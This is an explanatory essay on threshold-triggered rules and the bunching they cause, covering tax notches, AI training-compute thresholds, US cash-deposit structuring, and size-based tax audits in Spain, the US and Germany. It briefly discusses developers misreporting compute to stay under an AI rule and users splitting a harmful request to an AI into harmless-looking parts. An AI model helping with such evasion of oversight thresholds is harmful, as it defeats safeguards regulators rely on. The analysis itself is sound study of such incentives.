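# Threshold-triggered safeguards and the incentive to stay just below the trigger

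## Why a fixed trigger gives people a reason to stop just below it

Many rules take effect only when a number crosses a fixed line. Banks report cash deposits above a stated sum, tax offices watch firms above a stated size more closely, and some AI laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the owner of a flat paid yearly property tax of 40.68 shekels per square metre if the flat measured 120 square metres or less, and 54.70 if it was larger. The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so going slightly over 120 square metres added about 1,682 shekels to the yearly bill. *Buenas notches*, a survey of such jumps in tax systems (Slemrod, 2013), repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjoining flats, each under 120 square metres, and knocked down the walls between them.

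A rule like this, called a threshold trigger, applies a tax, a duty or a safeguard in full above a stated value of some measure and not at all below it. The number that officials compare with the threshold, here floor area, is the measured quantity. It is often a proxy, used because nobody can measure the real concern directly. A regulator who worries about dangerous AI models can count the arithmetic operations used to train one, but has no comparable way to measure danger. People can often change a proxy without changing what it stands for. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck soon appeared on the market with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back.

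Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it makes the total cost jump, and a kink if crossing it only raises the cost of each further unit. A threshold trigger normally creates a notch, because the whole duty applies at once. For example, an American couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a 50% tax credit on up to $2,000 of retirement savings, while a couple with $30,001 could claim only 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost $600. Ordinary income tax brackets are kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. Slemrod estimates that at least half of the undergraduates who begin a public finance class believe the US brackets are notches, and that about a quarter of those who finish it still do.

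### Ways to end up below a line

In 2022, an Italian sole trader whose yearly revenue passed €65,000 lost the right to a simple flat tax. Miglino and Roma, in *The Costs of Firm Growth*, examined records of all active Italian firms for that year and found 29% more firms just below this threshold than they would expect without it. A trader heading for €68,000 in revenue had several ways to stay below the threshold.

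The trader could stay below the threshold by doing less, for instance by turning down a job in December. This is a real response, since the activity itself shrinks. The trader could also leave an invoice out of the books, which is a reporting response, and the work would go on as before. A third option was to split the activity, for instance by putting part of the business in a relative's name or by holding an invoice back until January so that the revenue falls in another tax year. Splitting one transaction or task into parts that each fall below the threshold is called structuring, and the Jerusalem flats are an example.

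The threshold can also change, so traders can lobby for a higher one or wait for it. Italy raised its flat-tax limit to €85,000 in 2023, and Miglino and Roma find that firms were already starting to cluster near that amount in the 2022 data.

Some traders earn €64,000 for reasons unrelated to the threshold, and at most thresholds such traders are the majority of those just below. One trader's position just below a threshold is therefore not evidence of avoidance.

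A real response reduces the measured activity, which helps anyone who relies on the safeguard if the proxy is a good one. A reporting response leaves the activity unchanged and makes the record inaccurate.

### A developer facing a compute threshold

A small model shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a company is choosing how much training compute to buy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Call this amount C. The benefit of the run is b·ln C, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of compute adds the same benefit. Each unit of compute costs p. With no rule in force, the company maximises

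b·ln C − p·C,

and it buys compute until the last unit adds exactly what it costs. That happens at C = b/p.

Now a law imposes a fixed cost F, for audits, reports and delay, on any run above a threshold T. A run exactly at the threshold costs K = pT. The company's preferred run size is b/p, and r is that size divided by T, so a company with r = 1.2 would like to train 20% above the threshold. Since b/p = rT, we have b = rK.

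Only two choices make sense for a company with r above 1. If it crosses the line it owes F whatever the size of the run, so it may as well train at its preferred size. If it stays below, it should go right up to T, because its payoff is still rising there. Moving from T to rT brings extra benefit of b·ln r, which equals K·r·ln r, and costs K·(r − 1) in extra compute. Before the fixed cost, the net gain from crossing is therefore K·(r·ln r − r + 1). The company stops at the line when this gain is smaller than F, that is, when

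r·ln r − r + 1 < F/K.

If a run at the line costs $100 million, the condition gives these results.

| Fixed cost of crossing | Share of K | Runs held back to the line |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.5% | Those that would have cost up to about $110 million |
| $2 million | 2% | Those that would have cost up to about $121 million |
| $10 million | 10% | Those that would have cost up to about $148 million |

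A compliance cost of half a percent can lead a company to cut a training run by a tenth, because a small change from its preferred spending loses it almost nothing. The company that would prefer to spend $110 million gets benefits worth about $10.48 million from the last $10 million of compute, so giving up that compute loses it only $480,000. Making the cut saves it a $500,000 compliance bill, which is more than it loses.

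A company's loss from staying below the line grows roughly with the square of how far over it the company wanted to be. The loss is about 0.5% of K for a company that wanted to be 10% over and about 2% for one that wanted to be 20% over. The range of companies held back therefore grows with the square root of the fixed cost, so a government that halves the cost of compliance narrows that range by only about 30%.

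This result depends little on the logarithm, because any payoff with a smooth peak is nearly flat at the top. A sharper peak only narrows the affected range. Runs pile up just below the trigger because the cost jumps there. If the cost rose smoothly with compute, the same company would shrink its run slightly, but nothing would hold it at a particular size.

Paperwork can be the fixed cost that keeps people below a threshold. *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects* (Alosa, 2025) describes a study of Finnish businesses with revenue near €8,500, the threshold above which they had to file for value-added tax. Paperwork, which the researchers valued at about €1,300, was the main reason businesses stayed below the threshold. Once the researchers accounted for it, their estimate of how strongly revenue responds to the tax itself fell from 0.55 to 0.016.

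### How economists measure bunching

The model predicts more cases just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain, and an empty stretch above it. Economists call this excess "bunching." The technique for measuring it grew out of research on income tax kinks around 2010. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem extended it to notches, using Pakistani tax returns, in their 2013 article *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.

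Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, sets out the procedure. The analyst sorts tax returns into narrow bands of income, 500 rupees wide in the Pakistani case, and counts the returns in each. A smooth curve then goes through the counts, leaving out a window around the line. Extended across the window, the curve stands in for the distribution that would exist without the notch. If c is the actual count in a band and ĉ is the value of the curve there, then

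- the excess B is the sum of (c − ĉ) over the bands in the window up to the line;
- the gap M is the sum of (ĉ − c) over the bands in the window beyond the line.

The lower edge of the window is usually easy to see because the pile is sharp, but the upper edge is harder to place because the gap fades out gradually. The analyst therefore starts with an upper edge close to the line and moves it outwards, refitting the curve each time, until M equals B. The two should be equal because everyone in the pile must have come from the gap.

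Pakistan's tax thresholds sit at round incomes, and many self-employed people there report their income in round thousands whatever the tax, so a simple count would treat this rounding as avoidance. Waseem therefore analyses separately the roughly 40% of self-employed filers who do not report in round thousands, and compares the clusters of filers at tax thresholds with those at equally round incomes where the tax does not change.

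Miglino and Roma add a check that any study of this kind could use. They measured bunching at placebo lines every €5,000 along the revenue scale, from €10,000 to €9 million, most of which trigger no rule. The excess at €65,000 was larger than at 99.9% of the other lines, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At €4 million, where a company must appoint a board of statutory auditors, the excess was 1.3%, but about three in ten lines showed more, so this is weak evidence of bunching. They found no excess at the revenue lines where firms must file fuller accounts.

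It is harder to tell from a pile how responsive people are. A thousand extra returns below a line could come from a thousand people who each moved a short way out of a crowded stretch of the income scale, or from a thousand who moved a long way out of a sparse one, and nobody can observe afterwards how crowded the stretch was. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the amount of bunching therefore does not reveal responsiveness without some assumption about the unseen distribution. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, proves a strict version of this for kinks. Two populations with different responsiveness can produce exactly the same observed incomes, so even unlimited data would not tell them apart. Smaller kinks reduce this ambiguity, but they also move fewer people, which increases sampling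 error. Huang adds that even a precisely measured spike can carry little information if most of it would exist without the policy.

It helps to build the smooth curve from a group that the rule does not affect, or from the same population before the rule began, as Alosa recommends. The objection also does not refute the more modest claim that the line changed somebody's behavior. In 2008 Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a second tax schedule, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found that the piles and gaps at the old notches disappeared, while the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching. The disappearance strongly suggests that the notches had caused the old piles.

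### The people who do not move

Pakistan's notches were large. At an income of 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and a wage earner's by 5,000. A self-employed person who earned 505,000 rupees therefore took home less than one who earned 500,000, and had presumably worked more for it. Economists call the range just above each notch strictly dominated, because a person in it could have more money and more free time by earning less. Nobody who understood the tax schedule and could adjust their income freely would stay in that range, whatever their preferences.

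Many people did stay in these ranges. In the roughly four million returns filed for 2006 to 2009, Waseem finds about 90% as many wage earners there as the smooth curve predicts, and 50 to 80% as many self-employed people. Even so, the excess of self-employed people just below the lines was between 1.7 and 5.5 times the height of the curve at the notches he measures. He estimates that if everyone had been able and willing to move, the excess would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners. This estimate assumes that the share of people who stay put is about the same throughout the range the movers left, an assumption Waseem regards as considerably stronger than the smoothness of the curve.

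Part of the explanation is practical, because a wage earner with a fixed contract cannot easily earn 1% less. Another part is misunderstanding. Among self-employed filers in the dominated ranges, 15 to 30% had calculated a tax bill that did not match their reported income, compared with 5 to 10% of those just below the thresholds. The mistakes tended not to last, as almost everyone had left the dominated ranges after three years. Newcomers replaced some of them, and bunching grew over the period.

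The developer model gives an upper limit on how strongly people respond to a threshold, because it assumes that everyone knows the rule and can adjust without difficulty. If few cases cluster just below a new threshold, that may only mean people have not yet learned where it is. How close AI developers come to this upper limit is a matter of judgement. They are few, employ lawyers, and plan large runs well in advance, which should make them more responsive than a Pakistani wage earner.

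### Why the pile does not show what people did

So far, the model lets the company stay at the threshold only by training less, but it might also train fully and record a lower figure. A company that would like to spend $120 million loses about $1.9 million by stopping at the $100 million threshold, and crossing it costs $2 million. If recording a figure at the threshold cost only $1 million in trouble and risk, the company would do that and run the full training. The regulator's records would show a run at the threshold either way, so bunching in those records can't distinguish less training from lower reporting.

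To distinguish real changes from misreporting, researchers need evidence beyond the bunching itself. One approach is to use a second record that the person concerned does not control, as researchers did with Spanish firms near a tax-enforcement threshold. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported. Both showed bunching, and the comparison suggests that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. *Tax design information and elasticities* (2024) studies a French reform that cut reporting duties for wealth-tax payers below a certain level of wealth. Their declared wealth then grew 20% more slowly per year on average, but their labour and capital incomes, as reported by third parties, did not respond. This pattern fits increased evasion better than a real loss of wealth.

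Another approach is to find a threshold that gives people almost no reason to change their honest behaviour. Waseem studies one in Pakistan's company tax. In most years between 2006 and 2010, a typical company owed the larger of 35% of its profit and 0.5% of its turnover. These were equal when profit was 1.43% of turnover. Below that point, claiming more costs saved no tax, so a company had no reason to invent them, but its incentive to produce and sell was almost the same as above it.

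Companies still clustered at 1.43%, and the cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax. If changes in real output had caused the clustering, a 1% change in the after-tax return to production would have had to change output by about 133%, which is implausible. False cost reports explain the clustering far more easily. Waseem estimates the change in evasion at around 65% of taxable profits, and the estimate hardly changes under any plausible assumption about how output responds.

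## Cash deposits split to stay under the $10,000 reporting line

Someone in the United States with a lot of cash can stay under the $10,000 reporting line by making several smaller deposits, without recording anything false. A Pakistani company had to invent costs to get to the side of its tax line where it owed less.

Banks, casinos and money services businesses (shops that wire money, cash checks and exchange currency) must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report identifies the person who carried the cash and the person it was for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury whose database police and tax investigators can search. The cash may be lawful, and a customer who crosses the line pays nothing. The customer loses only some privacy, which matters far more to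 a drug dealer than to most other people, who care very little about it.

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which means the threshold's real value had fallen by about six-sevenths. Institutions filed roughly 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO calculates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90% in each year.

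### Three deposits of $9,000

If someone splits $27,000 in cash into three deposits of $9,000, a bank that looked at each deposit alone would never file a report. In 1987 the Treasury closed part of this gap with an aggregation rule, which requires a bank to add up all the cash it knows was deposited by or for one person during one business day and compare the total with the threshold. Under the federal bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the total covers all of a bank's domestic branches, and deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

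| How the $27,000 arrives | What the bank compares with $10,000 | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank on Tuesday | $27,000, if the bank knows one person is behind all three | Yes |
| $9,000 at one bank on Saturday, Sunday and Monday | $27,000, all counted as Monday's | Yes |
| $9,000 at one bank on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday | $9,000 each day | No |
| $9,000 at each of three different banks on Tuesday | $9,000 at each bank | No |
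| $9,000 from each of three friends, into their own accounts at one bank, on Tuesday | $9,000 each, unless the bank knows they are acting for one person | No |

Each bank totals a customer's cash deposits separately for each business day. A person who deposits $9,000 at the same bank every business day can therefore deposit more than $2 million a year without triggering a currency transaction report. A longer window would catch more splitting, but also more ordinary trade. For example, a café that deposits $2,500 every weekday would exceed a weekly threshold of $10,000, though its daily deposits are far below that amount.

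The rule also depends on what the bank knows. Some banks GAO interviewed recorded who carried the cash for every transaction, and one large bank started at $500, but three large banks did not collect this information below $10,000. A bank that doesn't ask will probably not notice one stranger paying $9,000 into each of three customers' accounts. FinCEN guidance also discusses a person who owned three separately incorporated businesses and regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses, which is a reason to add their deposits together. A bank must work out which deposits belong together before it can add them up, and the same difficulty arises when a user splits a harmful request to an AI system into harmless-looking questions, or a developer spreads training over several runs.

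Some investigators told GAO that large combined reports also cause problems, because they mix unrelated transactions and make money harder to trace. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties.

### The crime of splitting

In 1986 Congress made it a crime, under 31 U.S.C. 5324, to structure a transaction for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement. The law applies even when the deposits are made on different days or at different banks. Three deposits of $9,000 are a crime only if the depositor split the money to evade the report, and prosecutors have to prove that purpose.

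The leading case on what prosecutors must prove is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, which gave him a week to pay. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's *Ratzlaf v. United States*, he came back with $100,000 in cash, and an employee told him that casinos and banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. He then went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

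Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. The justices disagreed about whether that was enough to convict him. The criminal penalty applied to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people split cash for reasons other than crime, such as fear of burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

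Few depositors leave evidence of what they know about the law, so the ruling made convictions much harder to get. Congress reversed its effect later that year with the Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994, which gave structuring its own penalty without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now need to show only that the depositor knew about the reporting duty and split the cash to avoid it. A person who does this with lawful, fully taxed earnings can go to prison for up to five years, even without knowing it is a crime.

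### Reports that rest on judgement

Making it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report helps only if someone notices the splitting. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it suspects that a transaction involves a crime or that a customer is structuring. The minimum amount has long been $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for most money services businesses, and several smaller deposits can add up to it. Because staff judge whether a pattern looks suspicious, a depositor cannot work out in advance how many $9,000 deposits are safe.

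GAO found that institutions recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities on suspicious activity reports in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. This figure counts what bank staff suspected rather than measuring bunching, so it includes some innocent customers and leaves out any splitting that staff missed. Economists could not use FinCEN's data to draw the smooth curve needed to estimate bunching, because FinCEN has no general record of deposits below $10,000.

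Many investigators see this splitting as useful. Officials at many agencies told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 reports and change their behaviour to avoid them, which exposes them to suspicious activity reports. Each small deposit gives bank staff another chance to notice something. If the officials are right, the reporting line can help catch criminals who never cross it. The evidence is mostly their own testimony, because few agencies track whether currency transaction reports lead to charges or convictions.

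### Seizing money because of the size of the deposits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized money from people whose deposits looked like structuring. It mostly used civil forfeiture, which allows the government to take property without convicting its owner or even charging anyone. In 2013 two IRS agents told Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa, that the agency was taking $33,000 from her bank account. Nobody ever accused her of a crime, according to Reason.

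The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published an audit of such cases in 2017. In 252 (91%) of the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could determine the source of the money, they found no evidence of an illegal source or any other illegal activity. Of those 252 cases, 210 involved businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations, according to Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the government kept about $17 million, or roughly $75,000 a case, in 231 cases with a legal source and no sign of a tax violation. The owners had to prove their innocence, and many gave up.

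Many of the owners in the 91% may have split their takings on purpose, and the statute makes no exception for lawful money. The sample also covers only cases that the IRS chose to pursue, so the share among all people who split deposits could be different. But if the aim was to take money from criminals, the pattern of deposits was a poor guide, because the auditors found illegal activity in only about one case in eleven. Restaurants are far more common than careful launderers, and a restaurant that takes in $9,000 between trips to the bank produces much the same statement as a launderer does.

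In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring except, as TIGTA describes the policy, in exceptional circumstances. TIGTA found that the IRS still mishandled some cases afterwards. Congress wrote the restriction into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal another crime. Structuring lawful money remains an offence. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators told banks that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that the bank also needs some reason to suspect the customer was trying to evade the reporting rule.

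### A $200 line near the border

FinCEN had responded to splitting differently in March 2025, by lowering the reporting line. It ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. According to an internal FinCEN memo, this would capture nearly all the transactions that drug cartels might split, while leaving out trivial sums. The line for banks in those ZIP codes stayed at $10,000.

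The businesses sued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) cites one business that had filed 5 reports a month and estimated that it would need to file 6,000. At FinCEN's figure of about 24 minutes a report for such businesses, that would take 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 full-time employees. The judge asked why the line should be $200 and not $199. He also found that FinCEN had not considered how cartels would respond, although they could use shops in neighbouring ZIP codes. According to one document in FinCEN's file, moving $1 million in average-sized remittances of $390 would take about 2,564 transfers, and cartels turn to China-based launderers and cryptocurrency instead.

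Customers did start to leave. McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) describes a small money transfer shop in San Diego where the order applied for a single week. The owner's own lawsuit estimates that the shop lost 50 to 60% of the customers to whom the owner explained the new rule. A competitor outside the covered area was five minutes away by car. Moving a transaction to a place with lighter rules is a form of regulatory arbitrage, and it requires no splitting. The estimate doesn't show whether the customers who left had anything to hide or just disliked giving their personal details to the government.

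District courts in Texas and California blocked FinCEN's order in May 2025. A divided Ninth Circuit upheld the California injunction on July 13, 2026. It found that the order was probably a general rule, which FinCEN could not issue without public comment, and that FinCEN had probably ignored the cost of compliance. The Fifth Circuit upheld a block on the order on December 7, 2026, and its chief judge wrote that FinCEN "simply plucked the number out of thin air", according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). The Texas district court also thought the order probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but the Ninth Circuit declined to decide that question, according to The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026).

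FinCEN meanwhile replaced the order several times and raised its reporting threshold to $1,000. The September 2026 version covers cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000 at certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

### Whether to raise the $10,000 line

From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed in those years. GAO warns that this is a rough measure of use, because an investigator can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read a summary without opening the report. GAO estimated from a survey that 91% of agencies considered the reports important to their work, but that 64% could have used suspicious activity reports about as efficiently. From 2020 to 2022, IRS criminal investigators traced about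 35 cases a year to currency transaction reports, while institutions filed around 18 million of the reports a year.

A higher line would spare many lawful customers from being reported and save banks work, but it would also make splitting easier. Someone with $270,000 needs at least 27 deposits to stay within a $10,000 line but only 9 to stay within a $30,000 one, so bank staff would have a third as many chances to notice. Inflation has made splitting harder since 1972, because hiding the same real amount now takes about seven times as many deposits.

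The American Bankers Association, which represents the banks that file most of the reports, wants the reporting line raised to at least $30,000. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds and might also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The standard line was still $10,000 in early December 2026.

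## Firms that report turnover just under a tax-enforcement line

Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit oversees companies with yearly revenue above €6 million. It is a branch of the tax authority with more auditors per company than the rest. Tax rates and filing procedures are the same on both sides of the line, so crossing it changes only how closely officials check the accounts. The unit works much like a monitor that switches on at a set value.

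In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that companies cluster just below this line, €6.01 million (one billion pesetas), to avoid the unit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2017) explain in the article's online appendix how a company enters and leaves the unit. Each January the company reports its revenue for the year just ended. If the figure is above the line, the unit takes over and reviews all the returns for that year. The company knows that if its revenue later drops below the line for one year, it will leave the unit the next year, and the unit won't review its returns for the year of the drop.

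The authority adds companies' sales together only if they file tax as a single group, which requires the parent to own at least 75% of a subsidiary. An owner can therefore have two companies with €5 million of sales each and stay outside the unit if they file separately.

### How far Spanish companies moved

The study uses accounts that companies must file with Spain's Commercial Registry. These accounts cover more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007, when the enforcement line did not change. The final dataset contains 285,570 yearly accounts.

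DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, summarise the 2018 article's estimate as a revenue cut of €0.3 to €0.5 million among companies that respond to the line. A working-paper version covering the same years, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), gives a similar range of €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7% of revenue. It also gives an average of €94,000, or 1.6%, across all companies near the line, including those that did not respond. Together, these figures imply that between a fifth and a third of the companies within reach of the line moved below it.

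A second revenue limit helps show that companies were avoiding auditors in particular. Companies below it paid corporate tax at 30% instead of 35% on their first €90,121 of profit (€120,202 from 2005), and the government moved the limit several times. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found bunching at this limit only in 2004, when it coincided with the Large Taxpayers Unit's line. The relief was worth at most about €4,500 a year before 2005, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of €6 million, and companies apparently thought avoiding the unit was worth more.

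### Why companies with better records moved more

Wholesalers and manufacturers bunched more than shops and restaurants. This may seem odd, since a restaurant that takes cash can hide sales far more easily than a wholesaler can. The model in Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's working paper explains it. A company that hides u euros of revenue expects to gain

t·u·[1 − φ·h(u)·(1 + θ)] − κ(u),

where t is the tax rate and θ is the fine as a share of the tax evaded. The last term, κ(u), is the cost of hiding the money, for instance by keeping a second set of books or refusing card payments. The chance of detection is φ·h(u). Here h(u) depends on the evidence that hidden sales leave behind, and φ on how hard officials look for it. Because the two multiply, extra auditors achieve little where there is little evidence to examine.

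Suppose a wholesaler and a restaurant each hide €200,000. The tax rate is 35%, the fine equals the tax evaded, and the unit doubles the chance of detection for firms above the line. The wholesaler's chance rises from 10% to 20%, and its expected gain before hiding costs falls from €56,000 to €42,000. The restaurant's chance rises from 1% to 2%, and its gain falls from €68,600 to €67,200. Crossing the line therefore costs the wholesaler €14,000 and the restaurant €1,400.

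Sales to other businesses leave more evidence because Spanish companies must report their dealings with all their suppliers and clients, and auditors use software to compare the two sides' reports. A restaurant's customers don't file such reports. In the appendix, the average cut in reported revenue is about €138,000 for wholesalers and €81,000 for retailers. Across 16 sectors, the share of sales that goes to final consumers accounts for 29% of the variation in bunching, while the typical number of employees accounts for 2%.

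When many firms report turnover just below the threshold, it can be a sign that the monitoring above it works. If companies had not tried to stay below the Large Taxpayers Unit's threshold, one explanation would have been that its auditors rarely found anything.

### Hidden sales or lost sales

A company reporting turnover just below €6 million may have turned away customers or left invoices out of its books. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez distinguish the two by comparing companies' reported spending on materials and wages, as a share of revenue, on each side of the line.

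| What companies below the line did | Materials share when crossing the line | Wage share when crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Sold less | Rises | Rises |
| Hid sales | Falls | Falls |
| Hid sales, overstated materials and understated wages | Falls | Rises |
| Pattern in the accounts | Falls | Rises |

Companies that stay below the line by actually selling less are more productive than others of the same size. They need less material and labour for each euro of revenue, which lowers the shares of revenue spent on materials and labour just below the line. Companies that hide sales raise these shares, because they still report their purchases and wages but only part of their revenue. A company that evades tax in several ways will also invent purchases to reduce its corporate tax and value-added tax, and pay some wages off the books to avoid payroll tax.

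The accounts match this last pattern. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that real cuts in sales could not produce these shares on their own, though they don't treat the shares as proof of cause. Some companies may still have sold less, but we can't tell how many from the shares.

Companies above the line also report taxable profit of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% below it. The gap continues well away from the line, so the companies that bunch cannot account for all of it. For a company with revenue of €7 million, one percentage point is €70,000 of profit, or €24,500 of tax at 35%.

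Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain would gain substantially from extending the unit to smaller companies. Closer monitoring would reduce the effort that companies waste on concealment, at a fairly small administrative cost, and the government could return the extra revenue to taxpayers. Their calculation is for a small extension. Some companies near the lower line would presumably start to report less turnover to stay below it.

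### American corporations at the $10 million line

The US Internal Revenue Service sorts corporations by assets instead of revenue. In 2000 and 2001, its division for larger businesses handled corporations with at least $5 million in assets. The minimum rose to $10 million in 2002. DeBacker and colleagues used the 2000 to 2010 tax returns of all C corporations, which pay tax on their own profits, and extended some estimates to 2011. Their main sample near the $10 million line contains 129,703 yearly returns.

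Researchers found no bunching just below the $5 million line in 2000 and 2001, or just below the $10 million line in 2002 and 2003, its first two years. Audit rates did not jump at $5 million, but in the first two years of the $10 million line they were already 7.5 percentage points higher just above it than just below it. Corporations started to bunch below $10 million in 2004, when this gap widened sharply.

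| Years | Extra chance of audit just above $10 million | Estimated cut in reported assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 4.7 points | None |
| 2002–03 | 7.5 points | None |
| 2004–05 | 13.7 points | $511,000 |
| 2006–07 | 10.0 points | $303,000 |
| 2008–09 | 9.2 points | $278,000 |
| 2010–11 | 4.4 points | $277,000 |

From 2004, C corporations above the line also had to file a new form, Schedule M-3, which explains differences between the profit in their accounts and the profit on their tax return. To separate the effect of the form from that of the audits, DeBacker and colleagues looked at S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on the profits. S corporations above the line had to file the form from 2006, but the IRS rarely audited S corporations on either side of the line. They did not bunch just below it in 2006 and 2007, so the researchers conclude that C corporations were mainly avoiding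 audits.

Some of the figures fit this explanation badly. The audit gap was nearly the same in 2003 (9.7 points) and 2005 (10.6 points), but corporations bunched only in 2005. The bunching estimate for 2010 and 2011 is as large as the one for the two years before, although the audit gap had halved. S corporations also bunched in 2008 and 2009, when their audit gap was only 1.4 points.

Awareness of the line may explain part of this. The IRS assigned corporations to its larger-business division without their having to do anything, so many owners may not have known where the line was. The full title of Schedule M-3 includes "Total Assets of $10 Million or More", so an accountant preparing a return for 2004 would very likely have noticed it. DeBacker and colleagues note that the form was more noticeable than the division. Corporations may have learned where the line was from the form and stayed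 below it to avoid the audits.

A small incentive was enough to keep corporations below the line. An audit of a corporation of this size takes an IRS agent about 67 hours and adds an average of about $50,000 to the tax bill. If the corporation spends the same number of hours at $100 an hour, a 10-percentage-point increase in its chance of audit has an expected cost of about $5,670. That is roughly 0.06% of its assets, yet the typical corporation cut its assets by 5% in 2004 and 2005. Corporations seem to lose very little by stopping slightly short of their preferred size, as in the example of the AI developer.

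American corporations appear to have held fewer assets, whereas Spanish companies mostly changed what they reported. A corporation that hid assets would show unusually high profit relative to the assets it reported, and the corporations just below the line did not. American corporations also had less to gain from misreporting, because understating assets does not directly reduce US tax, while hiding revenue in Spain lowered a company's tax as well as its chance of scrutiny. DeBacker and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

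The line also seems to have slowed growth. Among corporations with $8 to $12 million in assets in 2003, C corporations later grew more than S corporations, but the gap was about $980,000 smaller among those that started below $10 million.

### German companies that did not bunch

Germany's audit rates jump at size thresholds about as much as America's did, but German companies do not bunch just below them. Klimsa and Ullmann (2022), in *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms*, examined the 2010 tax returns of 2.68 million firms. The tax administration divides firms into four size classes, and in that year it audited 1% of very small firms, 3.5% of small ones, 6.9% of medium ones and 21.1% of large ones. A trading firm counted as large if it had more than €265,000 in profit or more than €6.9 million in revenue.

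Audit rates also rise somewhat with size within each class. After adjusting for this, Klimsa and Ullmann estimate that the rate jumps by about 10 percentage points at the line between medium and large firms, the same as the American gap in 2006 and 2007. They also estimate that a firm just above this line could save about 1.2% of its profit by dropping below it, not counting the time an audit takes.

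The study found no bunching at any of the three lines, for either profit or revenue. Separate tests by industry, state and tax district did not change the result, and neither did data for 2004 and 2007. The method can detect bunching. In the same tax data, it shows a clear excess of firms reporting profits just above zero, because German firms adjust their figures to avoid showing a loss.

Germany's rules make it harder to stay below a line than Spain's do.

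- A firm must keep both its profit and its revenue below the limits, because exceeding either one puts it in the higher class.
- The administration sorts firms only every three years. It uses the tax return from two or three years earlier, and firms do not know in advance which one it will choose.
- Each industry group has its own limits, and the ministry adjusts them before every round.

A trading firm that expects revenue of €7 million and wants to avoid the large class therefore has to keep both revenue and profit below their limits for two years running. A Spanish company only has to keep its revenue below the limit for one year. The adjustments to the limits probably matter less, because Germany has always raised them, so a firm that stays below the latest published limit will also be below the next one.

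Holding two figures down for two years is difficult, but that does not explain why firms a few hundred euros over a limit stay there, since they could get below it at almost no cost. Klimsa and Ullmann suspect that many firms do not find it worthwhile to learn the rules. The limits and audit rates are public, though, and the two cite a survey in which eight out of nine tax advisers named size class as the main influence on the chance of an audit. Advisers may still not keep track of which year's figures count.

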